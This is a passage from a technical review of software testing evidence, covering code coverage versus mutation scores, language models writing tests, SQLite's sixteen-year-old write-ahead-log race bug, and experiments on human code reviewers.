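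In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They compared how well coverage measures predicted the share of mutants killed, using the existing test suites of some 200 open-source Java projects, one per project. Statement coverage was the best predictor, ahead of block, branch and path coverage, and it predicted better for developer-written suites than for generated ones. Adding the number of tests to the model did not improve the prediction.

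The conflict is partly about how to score a test suite. Inozemtseva and Holmes used two scores. The raw score is the share of all mutants that the suite kills, and the normalised score is the share it kills of the mutants in code it runs. In their illustration, suite A runs 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, B has the higher raw score, 42% against 40%, but A tests the code it runs more thoroughly. The normalised score had the lowest correlations with coverage.

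Gopinath and colleagues object that dividing by the number of mutants covered removes the effect of coverage, so that a lack of correlation afterwards is a tautology. They are partly right, because anyone who wants to know how many defects a suite finds needs the raw score, which still correlated moderately with coverage at fixed size. But the normalised score addresses whether suites that run more code also check it better, and dividing does not fix the answer in advance. With sizes mixed, four of the five projects gave normalised correlations of 0.50 or more, which could not have happened if division always removed the link.

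Researchers also disagree about whether to hold suite size fixed at all. Chen and colleagues, a group that includes both Gopinath and Holmes, argue against it. Developers write tests for features, for bugs or to raise coverage, rather than to reach a set number of tests. If aiming for coverage makes a suite grow, fixing its size removes part of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure. A test is also a poor unit of size, because one test may contain a single check or dozens.

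Chen and colleagues instead built suites as a developer might. They picked tests at random and kept each one only if it raised coverage, until no test could raise it further. They built other suites the same way to detect mutants, and compared both kinds with random suites of the same size on the 231 real defects. Suites built for coverage found more defects than random ones, and at least as many as equally large suites built for mutants. But when coverage could rise no further, many mutants were still undetected. At every size, the best strategy was to add tests for coverage until it stopped rising, then add tests for mutants. The researchers also shrank suites that found a defect, keeping only the tests needed to preserve either coverage or mutation score. Most suites that preserved their mutation score still found the defect, but suites that preserved only their coverage often did not.

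The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Across projects, higher coverage goes with a better suite. Within one project, much of the advantage comes with having more tests, and researchers still dispute whether that is evidence for or against coverage as a measure of suite quality. Both 2014 papers found little benefit in stricter coverage measures. Inozemtseva and Holmes also suggested that the MC/DC requirement for aircraft software may add expense without necessarily adding quality. Their data can't support that, because none of their 31,000 suites came near the full coverage that aviation requires. The complete suites of their five projects reached only 9% to 70% on a criterion close to MC/DC.

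### Covered code that no test checks

A cruder experiment shows that tests can run code without checking what it does. In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) removed the entire body of one method at a time, substituting a fixed return value such as 0 where the method had to return something. They then reran the tests that covered the method and called it pseudo-tested if all the tests still passed.

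Their example is a class that keeps a running total, with a test that adds 6 and checks that the total is even. The test covers every method, statement and branch. If the programmer leaves the "add" method empty, the total stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

In six projects with unit tests, which each exercise a small piece of code, an average of 11% of covered methods were pseudo-tested. In eight projects with system tests, which run large parts of the program at once, the average was 35%, and individual projects ranged from 6% to 71%. The two groups were different projects, so the kind of test may not explain the whole gap. But the gap fits Abou Assi and colleagues' finding that tests running many methods at once are more likely to miss a wrong state.

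Niedermayr and colleagues conclude that coverage is a valid indicator for unit tests but not for system tests. This overstates its value for unit tests, because an empty method is about as blatant a defect as a program can have, and a suite that catches it may well miss a wrong boundary in the same method. Some pseudo-tested methods did only logging or similar work, but in 11 of the 14 projects more than half of the pseudo-tested methods were of medium or high importance, judging by their names.

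Schuler and Zeller introduced checked coverage to measure how much of the code that tests run is also checked. A tool traces backwards from each assertion to find the statements that influenced the value being checked. An assertion can still miss a defect in one of those statements. If a test of the shop's member discount asserts only that the price is below 100, the line that adds 60 counts as checked, although the test would still pass if the line added 6.

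*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) replaced the tracing with an experiment. Its tool forces the program to take the opposite branch for every branch outcome that a project's tests produce, then reruns the tests that reached that point. The outcome counts as checked only if the program's route changes and a test that used to pass now fails.

The researchers ran the experiment on eleven open-source Java libraries, whose tests covered 32,944 branch outcomes. For 80% of these, forcing the branch the other way made a test fail. For 18%, the program took a different route but every test still passed, and the remaining 2% were unclear. Even among the 2,609 methods with every branch outcome covered, 867 had at least one that the researchers could reverse without any test failing. In one method that builds a text description, the tests covered all eight outcomes but left seven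 unchecked, because they checked only whether the text existed and how it began.

Some unchecked outcomes don't point to a weak test. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 unchecked outcomes, using Claude Opus 5.5 for a first reading and checking each explanation by hand. In eight, reversing the branch left the relevant result unchanged, for instance because the branch was only a shortcut to the same answer. Two needed a stronger assertion, and eleven needed a different input. The sample is small, but it suggests that better assertions alone would close only a little of the gap.

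Their main example shows why the input matters. A function decides whether two intervals touch without overlapping, and one test calls it on 0–10 and 10–20, which touch, and then on 0–10 and 5–20, which overlap. If the programmer compares the end of the first interval with the start of the second using "less than or equal to" instead of "equal to", both checks still pass. Only two intervals with a gap between them, such as 0–10 and 15–20, reveal the mistake, and testing them covers no new branch. The original test executes all the code and has a sound oracle, but it misses this one-character defect, and the coverage report doesn't show the problem.

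Rahman and colleagues also compared their method with the older tracing approach. Tests failed to detect a reversal in 19% of the outcomes that tracing had counted as checked. When the researchers planted other defects, the ones in code behind unchecked outcomes were 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to go undetected than the ones in code behind checked outcomes, depending on the project.

### When AI writes both the code and the tests

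In all of these experiments, people wrote the code and most of the tests. Two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with language models writing both. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) had a model write solutions to programming exercises from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, and kept incorrect solutions that passed a few initial tests. They then asked a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write more tests.

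In one condition, they showed the model the faulty program with its unexecuted lines marked, so that it could raise code coverage. In the other, they marked the sentences of the task description that no test yet addressed, a measure they call prompt coverage. They counted a defect as triggered if some new test made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

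| Collection | Guide for new tests | Triggered | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 defects) | code coverage | 54 (61.4%) | 16 (18.2%) |
| HumanEval+ (88 defects) | prompt coverage | 81 (92.0%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench (68 defects) | code coverage | 35 (51.5%) | 16 (23.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench (68 defects) | prompt coverage | 52 (76.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

Tambon and colleagues write that tests guided by code coverage triggered about three times as many defects as they detected. That is true on HumanEval+, but on LiveCodeBench the ratio is a little over two.

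A test that triggers a defect still misses it when its expected value is wrong or too vague. If a model is shown the shop's price function and asked for a test that covers a customer with both discounts, it can follow the code to −10 and write −10 as the expected value. This is another implementation-derived oracle. It arises because the researchers asked the model to raise coverage and gave it the code to work from.

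The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about coverage as a measure than it first appears. The two conditions differ in what they measure and in what the test writer sees, and the second difference probably accounts for much of the result. However, code coverage can miss defects caused by missing code. In one exercise, a function should average the whole numbers from n to m, and return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version omits the −1 rule. Any ordinary test runs every statement in that version, so adding a test for the missing rule doesn't raise coverage. A marked-up task description would direct the test writer to the rule.

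Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, started from 233,300 programs that five models had written for four collections of tasks. Of these, 73,785 behaved differently from the reference solution. Almost any test would expose most of these defects. Hamidi and colleagues discarded every defect that a quarter or more of the available tests could expose, then kept the hardest remaining one for each task and model, which left 6,066.

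They had models write a large pool of tests, and drew suites from it that matched the pool's full statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. On average, the suites matched on statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the hard defects, those matched on branch coverage 38.9%, and those matched on mutation score 32.2%. The suites detected only 1% to 2% of the hard defects. The gap between triggering and detection was widest where defects were easiest to trigger. On one collection, suites triggered about 80% of the defects in GPT-5-mini's code and detected about 1%.

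Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code, kept the inputs that triggered defects, and asked the model to work out the expected results from the task description. Detection improved by around 6.6% on average, and in the best case rose from 1% to 28.6%. Only suites chosen for mutation score benefited, probably because correcting an assertion changes which mutants a test kills but not which lines it runs, so selection by coverage doesn't favor the corrected tests.

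The detection rates are near zero partly because the researchers selected defects that were hard to expose. Half of the task descriptions were deliberately ambiguous or incomplete, so some of the "defects" are guesses that the model had no way of getting right. This also weakens Hamidi and colleagues' suggestion that models make different kinds of mistakes from people, which they base on how poorly mutants matched these defects. All the models in both studies are small or have since been surpassed by newer ones.

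A stronger model might still have this problem. If it traces code more accurately, it will arrive at the wrong price of −10 more reliably. It is also more likely to recognise that a negative price is absurd, but that won't help when a wrong answer looks plausible. Projects that use agents to write tests would do better to have them take expected values from the specification, without showing them the code, and to treat coverage as a list of places to look.

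### Artificial defects and sampled suites

Nearly all the large experiments plant defects or collect old ones, then draw suites from a pool of existing tests. A random subset of a finished suite differs from the suite a team has halfway through testing. The subset contains tests for obscure cases that somebody wrote after a bug report, and lacks some of the basic tests that any team would write first. Because every test comes from the pool, a defect that the whole pool misses also stays undetected at every level of coverage.

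A mutation score also weights all planted defects equally, so a mutant that alters a log message counts as much as one that corrupts stored data. But Adams found at IBM that about 2% of faults caused most failures. A mutation score of 95% therefore doesn't show whether the 5% of mutants the tests missed are important.

Using real defects avoids the problem of artificial ones, but researchers still have to filter them. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and ended with 357. Some would not compile, and others mixed the fix with unrelated work that the researchers couldn't separate. They dropped 399 more because no suitable test reproduced the defect or because the change had not touched the program's code. They also excluded tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and Rahman and colleagues kept only tests that behaved identically twice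 in a row. These rules are sensible for a repeatable experiment, but they would almost always exclude a defect that appears once in a thousand runs, when two parts of a program happen to write to the same value at the same moment.

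## Records of released software: which defects get past thorough tests

Experiments on test suites can study only the defects that some available test exposes. Records of released software also include defects that every test missed, because users run programs in ways that testers never tried and report what goes wrong. But developers don't choose at random which code to test, so comparisons of well-tested and untested code also reflect differences in difficulty, age, use and authorship.

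### Coverage and bugs reported after release

In 2009 Audris Mockus and two colleagues compared test coverage with the defects found after testing in two industrial programs, Microsoft's Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system made by Avaya. Better-covered code had slightly fewer defects at Avaya but more at Microsoft, according to *Code coverage and postrelease defects* (Kochhar, Lo and colleagues, 2017). *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (Schulte, Fraser and Herbold, 2026) reports that Mockus's team then adjusted for factors such as how often developers had changed each file, and concluded that higher coverage goes with better quality. Teams may write more tests for code they expect to cause trouble, which could explain the Microsoft result.

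Kochhar and colleagues ran a much broader study, on 100 open-source Java projects of 5,000 to 238,000 lines. For each project they chose a release at least six months old, so that users had had time to report bugs. They ran the project's own tests, measured coverage with a tool that combines line and branch coverage into one figure, and counted the bugs reported against that release in the project's tracker.

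Kochhar and colleagues then compared the ranking of projects by coverage with the ranking by number of bugs, using Spearman's ρ. It is −1 if more coverage always goes with fewer bugs, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They found −0.06 for number of bugs and 0.16 for bugs per line of code, neither statistically significant. Dividing coverage by the program's cyclomatic complexity gave a significant −0.36, but this probably reflects size, because large programs have both higher complexity and more bugs. The correlation disappeared when they counted bugs per line.

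Average coverage in these projects was 38%, and only eight exceeded 75%, so the study provides little evidence about programs near full coverage. Kochhar and colleagues also had no measure of how many people used each project. Popular projects get more bug reports and may well have more tests too.

They repeated the analysis on 33,798 individual files and got a ρ of −0.02, from which they concluded that coverage has no impact on post-release bugs at the file level. Their own counts suggest otherwise:

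| Coverage of the file | Files | Bugs | Bugs per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 30% | 20,212 | 588 | 27 |
| 30% to 60% | 2,734 | 84 | 22 |
| 60% to 80% | 3,644 | 78 | 16 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 91 | 14 |

The best-covered files had about half as many bugs per line as the worst-covered. The correlation between coverage and bugs is close to zero mainly because at least 97% of the files had no recorded bug, so nearly all of them have the same bug count. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of problem in experiments where almost every test suite catches the defect. In a regression that accounts for complexity, frequency of change and links to other files, each extra percentage point of branch coverage was associated with 0.3% fewer bugs. Kochhar and colleagues call this effect very small, but if it held across the whole range, a fully covered file would have about a quarter fewer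 bugs than an uncovered one.

The file-level data leave out most of the bugs, though, because developers often don't mention a bug's number when they fix it. Kochhar and colleagues could trace fewer than four in ten of the roughly 2,270 bugs listed in the trackers to particular files.

Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues (2016), in *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, tracked individual statements instead. They measured the test coverage of 49 Java projects as of 1 December 2014, then counted the later bug fixes that touched each statement. They stopped counting for a statement once somebody changed it for another reason, since the old tests might no longer apply.

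Statements that at least one test had run later received 0.68 bug fixes on average, compared with 1.20 for statements that no test had run. For whole methods, the averages were 0.40 and 0.87 fixes per statement. Statements with a mutation score of at least 75% averaged 0.58 fixes, and the rest averaged 1.16. These averages are too high to cover every statement in a program, so they probably cover only statements that somebody later changed.

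The degree of coverage correlated only weakly with the number of later fixes (about −0.1), so knowing that one method has 70% coverage and another 80% hardly helps to predict which will need more fixes. Ahmed and colleagues recommend dividing code into rough classes, such as untested, poorly tested and well tested, and starting with the untested code.

They consider three explanations for the twofold difference. Some unknown property of the code might attract tests and also prevent bugs, careful developers might both write tests and make fewer mistakes, or the tests might have caught bugs before the starting date. They think the last is the main cause and admit that the second may play a part, but the data can't separate the two. They counted bug fixes with an automatic classifier that recognised only 43% of the bug-fixing changes, and 37% of the changes it flagged were not bug fixes. Errors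 like these usually make a difference look smaller, so the true difference may be larger.

Other biases shrink the apparent benefit of tests. If developers test risky code more, well-tested code starts with more bugs. And a bug in code that nobody tests may stay unreported because few people use that code either. But Schulte and colleagues expect complicated changes to be harder to test and more likely to contain bugs, which would make coverage look more useful than it is. Their paper describes a planned study of 20 JavaScript and TypeScript projects that would adjust for these factors, developers' experience, and the thoroughness of review. The study has no results yet.

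*Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?* (2019) traced crash reports to the methods that had failed, 9,523 of which had unit tests, and found no sign that unit-tested code fails less. This conflicts with Ahmed and colleagues' result, though the two studies count different things. Crashes depend heavily on how often a method runs, and developers are likely to test the methods that run most.

Even on the favourable reading, tested code still had about half as many bugs as untested code. All these studies count only bugs that somebody noticed. If Kochhar and colleagues had included SQLite in 2013, its write-ahead log would have looked better than it was, because it contained a defect that nobody identified for another 13 years.

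### SQLite's sixteen-year-old bug

Li (2026) reports in *SQLite's Creator Promised to Support It Until 2050* that the SQLite database library runs in every iPhone and Android phone. Since October, its developers have received a flood of AI-written bug reports, many of them mistaken.

The SQLite library has about 156,000 lines of code, and its developers have written 590 times as much test code. Their tests reach 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC of the core, and they run about 248.5 million tests before each release. They also have stress programs in which several threads or processes read and write one database at the same time.

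On 3 March 2026 one of SQLite's developers found a defect that could corrupt databases. The developers call it the WAL-reset bug, after the write-ahead log (WAL), and say it was probably present in every version from July 2010 to January 2026.

In write-ahead logging, SQLite adds each changed page, a small block of the database, to a separate log file. From time to time, an operation called a checkpoint copies the logged pages into the database. A shared counter records how many pages of the log have been copied. When the counter equals the length of the log, the next write may restart the log from the beginning, overwriting the old pages and resetting the counter to zero.

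A checkpoint first makes a private record of the log's length, then compares the shared counter with that record to decide whether it has anything to copy. If a write restarts the log between these two steps, the checkpoint compares a new counter with an out-of-date length.

Manino and Carretero (2026), in *Hunting a 16-year-old SQLite bug with TLA+*, give a sequence that loses data. In simplified form, with pages numbered in the order in which the program writes them, it runs like this:

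| Event | Log | Counter | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first checkpoint copies pages 1 and 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| A second checkpoint starts and notes that the log has 2 pages | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| A write restarts the log with page 3 | 3 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| The second checkpoint copies page 3 and sets the counter to 2, the length it noted | 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A write adds page 4 | 3, 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
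| A write restarts the log with page 5, because the counter equals the log's length | 5 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A checkpoint copies page 5 | 5 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |

Page 4 is lost, although SQLite had confirmed the write. The counter should have been 1 after the second checkpoint, but it was one too high, so page 4 appeared to be in the database already. SQLite's own account ends slightly differently. The log grows longer than it was at the first checkpoint, and the next checkpoint skips pages that the counter wrongly counts as already in the database. The database becomes corrupt because other pages that did arrive, such as index pages, refer to the missing ones.

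This is a data race, in which two threads use the same memory without coordinating and the result depends on which gets there first. Every step in the table also happens in normal operation. The check that the counter is below the noted length passes whenever a checkpoint has pages to copy, so ordinary tests cover that branch. Coverage records which branches ran, but not what another thread did in between.

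The defect was also a missing check. Each restart changes an identifying number, called a salt, in the log. The repaired checkpoint compares the current salt with the salt from when the checkpoint began, and copies nothing if they differ. Before the repair, the code had no such comparison for a coverage tool to count.

SQLite's developers never managed to trigger the bug by ordinary testing. To confirm the fix, they had to add code that forces a write at the exact moment needed to trigger the bug. They estimate that in actual use the bug occurs no more often than failures of solid-state drives or memory errors caused by cosmic rays.

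### How a customer's outages exposed it

Tailscale, which links customers' devices into private networks, keeps their configuration data in separate SQLite databases. *How we tracked down a 16-year-old SQLite bug* (Chan, 2026) describes 19 corruptions of these databases in six months, beginning in August 2025. Most programs let SQLite decide when to run a checkpoint, but Tailscale's servers ran checkpoints themselves, very often, so that they could back up the whole database every few minutes. This gave the race condition behind the bug many more chances to occur.

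The engineers found nothing wrong in their own code and nothing that the incidents had in common. They couldn't reproduce the corruption, so they had to collect evidence from the live system. Incidents were hours or weeks apart, with one gap of six weeks.

To recover faster, the engineers began to log every command that changed a database, so that they could replay the commands on a clean backup. The first clue came when the replay failed in two incidents because later transactions could not read data that an earlier one had saved. The second clue was in the servers' statistics, which showed checkpoints copying more pages than the log contained. This fits the fourth row of the table above, where the counter stands at 2 and the log has one page.

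Tailscale had paid for support from SQLite's developers, who wrote a layer that recorded every operation on the database files. After the next corruption, they used the recordings to find the race.

To confirm that its servers really met the conditions for the bug, Tailscale added a warning that would fire when a write and a restart of the log collided. Two months later the warning fired once, without any corruption. Chan reports four more months without an incident and calls the bug the likely cause. But 19 corruptions in six months is about one every ten days, so a first warning after two months is surprisingly late. Chan doesn't explain the gap. The engineers had fixed dozens of other problems during the investigation, and one of those fixes may have made the collision rarer.

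### Finding the race again

Manino and Carretero work on dqlite, a database built on SQLite, at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. They used model checking to find out whether dqlite had the same defect. In model checking, an engineer writes a simplified description of a system, with variables and the steps that may change them, and states a rule that must always hold. A program called a model checker then tries the steps in every possible order and looks for a state that breaks the rule.

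Their model, written in a language called TLA+, reduces each page to a number and leaves out reading. A write takes two steps and a checkpoint takes three. They required that no page be missing from the database. The checker quickly found a sequence of 20 states that broke this rule and closely matched SQLite's description of the bug. When they added SQLite's repair to the model, the checker found no violation. It also found none for dqlite, which never lets a write and a checkpoint run at the same time.

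This is possible because the model is so small that one write and one checkpoint can interleave in only ten ways. If each took 20 steps, there would be about 138 billion ways. A stress test of the real program tries a tiny fraction of its possible interleavings and tends to repeat the same few.

However, whoever writes a model has to decide what to leave out. Manino and Carretero already knew about the bug, so they knew to split the checkpoint where it reads the counter. If they had modelled a checkpoint as a single step, the checker would have found nothing wrong. A model also contains only the behaviour that its author wrote into it, which may differ from what the code does. Writing a model takes time, too. Nambi (2026) modelled SQLite's programming interface with a similar tool, Quint, and found a counterexample, but complained on SQLite's forum about how long it took.

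Antithesis, a company that sells testing by deterministic simulation, ran the real code. Normally the operating system decides when each thread runs, and nobody can repeat the exact timing. In a deterministic simulation, the testing system controls the timing, so it can try many orders of execution and replay a failing run exactly. Turso's *The final boss of reliability* describes a similar approach in a rewrite of SQLite, with a simulator that replaces parts of the system with substitutes.

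An Antithesis employee asked Claude to set up SQLite 3.51.2, the last version with the bug, and to write a simple workload of simultaneous writes and checkpoints. The checks, such as "no lost committed writes", would suit any database. The simulation exposed the bug in 15 minutes. Version 3.51.3, which contains the fix, passed the same test.

This is a vendor's account of a search for a known bug. The employee chose a version of SQLite that contained it and told Claude which part of the library to test. Nobody knows how long a search of the whole library would have taken, or how many false leads it would have produced. The simulator also handled the hard part of the search, since the workload was simple enough for a person to write. But neither the workload nor the checks depended on the details of the race, so a team that routinely simulated the write-ahead log would probably have found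 the bug years earlier.

### Other ways to search

Early fuzzers generated their inputs blindly and found little. American Fuzzy Lop, released in 2014, uses coverage to guide its search. It records which routes through the code each input takes, keeps any input that causes new behaviour, and makes small changes to it, gradually reaching rarely used code.

For a while after 2014, fuzzers found many problems in SQLite code that its developers had long tested to MC/DC standards. The developers now put most of their testing time into fuzzing. Their own fuzzer changes both the database file and the commands, and tries about 500 million cases a day. They see a conflict between the two methods, because full MC/DC discourages defensive checks that protect the program against the strange inputs a fuzzer produces. A check for something that should never happen has a branch that no test can reach.

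SQLite's developers also run 7.2 million queries on SQLite and on four other database systems and compare the results, to catch wrong answers as well as crashes. Some fuzzers vary the timing of threads. *DATA RACE*, an undated post on SQLite's forum, reports that one such tool found a race on the same counter that is involved in the WAL-reset bug, though between a different pair of operations.

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that must hold for every input, instead of listing expected answers, and a tool searches for an input that breaks the rule. For the shop's price function, the rule could be that no price may be negative. The tool would soon try a member with a coupon and get −10. The tester doesn't have to think of that customer but still has to come up with the rule.

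Memory and disks seldom fail during a test, so SQLite's developers simulate failures to test its error handling. They replace the function that supplies memory with one that fails on the first request and check that SQLite handles the failure. They then repeat the test with the second request failing, and so on until the operation finishes without a failure. They do the same with disk errors and sudden crashes. They also combine failures, for example by making memory run out while SQLite is recovering from a crash.

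Simulated failures are most useful for errors that occur at a bad moment. SQLite's list of known causes of corruption includes a 2013 case in which a program had closed its channel for error messages. The operating system gave that channel's number to the next file the program opened, which was a database. When an error occurred later, the program wrote its message into the middle of the database.

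Combination testing looks for settings that work alone but fail together. A bug report by Lee (2025) showed SQLite writing invalid pages to its log after undoing part of a transaction, in a test that sets five options. Testing every combination of settings quickly becomes impossible, but most failures depend on only a few settings. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database system. Depending on the system, a single condition was enough to trigger 29% to 68% of the failures, combinations of at most two conditions accounted for 70% to 97%, and combinations of at most three for 89% to 99%. No failure needed more than six.

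Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two settings. For the shop's two discounts, testing every pair means testing all four kinds of customer, which reveals the −10. Kuhn and colleagues' figures come only from failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed, so they may understate how often a failure needs a rare combination of many conditions.

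### Which defects escape full coverage

The main kinds of defect that get past thorough tests overlap. The WAL-reset bug, for example, was both a race and a missing case.

| Kind of defect | Why full coverage can miss it | Example | What can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing case | No line or branch exists to show up as untested | CrowdStrike's software did not check that its list had a 21st item | Tests written from the specification; fuzzing; review |
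| Boundary value | An ordinary value runs the same line as an extreme one | Java's binary search failed only on arrays of about a billion elements or more | Tests on both sides of each limit; property-based testing; review |
| Error handling | One forced error covers the code, whatever else the program was doing | An error message overwrote part of a database in 2013 | Simulated failures |
| Race or timing | Coverage does not record the order in which threads ran | SQLite's WAL-reset bug | Simulation; model checking |
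| Interacting settings | Testing each setting alone can run every branch | The invalid log pages that Lee reported | Combination testing |
| Numerical error | A slightly wrong number takes the same route as the right one | SQLite 3.52.0 rounded some timestamps differently and reported 13 sound Tailscale databases as corrupt | Comparison with an earlier version; property-based testing |
| State built up over long runs | A short test can run every line | The FAA warned in 2015 that the Boeing 787's generator controls could shut down after 248 days of continuous power | Simulation with a faster clock; review |
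| Misunderstood requirement | The tests can contain the same misunderstanding | NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software supplied thruster data in the wrong units | Review by somebody who knows the requirement |

A 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after about 248 days. A tester could wait that long, or set the counter close to its limit and run the test for a minute, but would first need to know about the counter.

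The defect behind the Mars Climate Orbiter failure is harder for automatic tools to catch. The ground software gave thruster data in pound-force seconds, but the specification required newton-seconds. The program didn't crash or produce an impossible value, so a fuzzer or simulator would have had nothing to report. A model checker could have helped only if its user had read the specification correctly and put the right units in the model.

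## Studies of human reviewers: what they catch and miss

Reading code can reveal some defects that tests miss. Any reader could have noticed the missing comparison in SQLite's checkpoint code, but nobody did for almost 16 years. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how often people find defects by reading designs and code. The results range from 3% to 82%, and most of the variation seems to come from how much effort the readers made and whether they knew what to look for.

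### Formal inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that Fagan developed at IBM. About four people, led by a trained moderator, first studied the material alone, with checklists of common errors. They then met while one of them talked it through, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. In effect, the team aimed for full branch coverage by reading, and judged for themselves whether the logic was correct. They were supposed to only find errors in the meeting and leave the repairs for later. Fagan limited each session to two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

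The insurer Aetna inspected the design and code of a COBOL program of 4,439 statements and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test turned up 8 more per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use turned up none. Inspection caught 82% of the known errors. Most of the logic errors were omissions, which coverage cannot reveal. In one systems-programming project at IBM, inspections caught about two thirds of the errors.

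Both figures combine design and code inspections, so reading the code alone caught a smaller share. Both also leave out errors nobody noticed, and rare ones may well not have surfaced in six months of use at one insurer. Fagan was also promoting his own method, although he warned that the results might not represent every situation.

### Reading against testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a controlled experiment with 32 professional programmers from NASA and a contractor, and 42 students. Their four small programs contained 34 defects, some original and some planted. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program:

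- Code reading: work out what each small piece of the program does, combine the pieces, and compare the result with the specification, without running anything.
- Functional testing: write tests from the specification, without seeing the code.
- Structural testing: write tests from the code until they run every statement, then get the specification and judge the outputs.

The professionals found 1.24 more defects per program by reading than by testing, which raised the share of defects they found by 16 percentage points. They also found 1.49 more per hour. Most of them had expected functional testing to work best. Among the students, reading did as well as functional testing and better than structural testing in one group, and the methods did not differ in the other. Of two earlier experiments that Basili and Selby cite, one found reading inferior and the other found no difference, though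 both used other ways of reading. So reading is not reliably better than testing, but here it did at least as well, even though the code had no comments.

The testers had trouble with the last of the four steps needed for a test to expose a defect, which is noticing the defect's effects. They noticed only 70% of the defects whose effects were visible in the output. Their tests ran 97% of the statements on average, and coverage had no correlation with the number of defects they found.

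The methods also found different defects. Reading was best at finding interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, like the mismatch behind the CrowdStrike outage. Functional testing was best at finding wrong conditions. Structural testing was poor at finding omissions, and 44% of the people using it on a program found none.

### Lighter review, with other purposes

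Few organisations still hold Fagan's inspection meetings. In modern code review, one or a few colleagues read a proposed change in an online tool when they have time. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, warn that findings about inspections do not fully apply to this lighter process, whose results are less predictable.

Reviewers want more from a review than a list of defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) summarises interviews in which developers at Microsoft and in open-source projects still named finding defects as the main goal, but also wanted to spread knowledge and discuss alternative solutions. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists further purposes recorded by Bacchelli and Bird, including improving the code, sharing ownership of it and keeping the team aware of changes.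 A review that finds no defect may still leave a second person able to maintain the code. Proposals to end most human review, such as the one in *The End of Code Review* (2026), would remove that benefit.

Records of ordinary reviews are a poor guide to the share of defects that reviewers catch. *First Come First Served* (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes) in 138 popular Java projects and found that only 12% received a comment from a person. Some reviewers who didn't comment may have read carefully and found nothing wrong. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found that less than 1% of review discussion in the open-source projects OpenStack and Qt concerned security defects, but neither figure shows how many defects the reviewers missed.

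### Experiments with planted defects

*First Come First Served* also reports an experiment in which 106 people, mostly software developers, reviewed a Java change containing two planted defects. The researchers asked them to review it as they normally would and did not mention the defects. One was in a function that sets a customer's discount. Its documentation gave 10% off to membership levels 2 to 4 and 25% off from level 5, but the code, slightly simplified, was:

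```
if level > 2 and level < 5:
    rate = 0.10
if level >= 5:
    rate = 0.25
```

Customers at level 2 get nothing. Tests of levels 1, 3 and 5 would all pass, even though together they would run every statement, satisfy MC/DC and take every path through this code. A reviewer only had to compare the first line with the documentation to find the defect, and 52 of the 106 (49%) found it. The other defect was a missing "break" in a list of countries, which made the program apply the British shipping rate and then double the result. Fifty reviewers (47%) found that one, and 30 found neither defect.

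The researchers had excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes, so these figures describe people who made some effort.

Braz and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when they know what kind of problem to look for. They gave 150 people, most of them software engineers, a 160-line change with two security flaws. The program wrote users' passwords to a log file when a database error occurred and protected stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak. The researchers gave one group no special instructions, told the others to focus on security, and gave two of those groups a checklist as well.

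| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| focus on security, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half, which is still a very large effect for one sentence of instruction.

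The checklists added no significant benefit, even though the short one contained only relevant questions, including items about both flaws. Reviewers who missed the flaws often said they had overlooked the code or lacked the knowledge. One uninstructed reviewer had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Reviewers who look for maintainability may not be looking for defects.

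Reviewers can miss a defect even after being told that one exists. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 participants to review a code change that failed to check its input. In one version the flaw followed a pattern familiar from textbooks, and in the other the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense. Reviewers found the textbook pattern far more easily. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let them look again, but 60 of the 146 still missed it.

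These reviewers were volunteers who didn't know the code and had nothing at stake. Colleagues who know a project might do better, but they also have deadlines and other work.

### Size, time and familiarity

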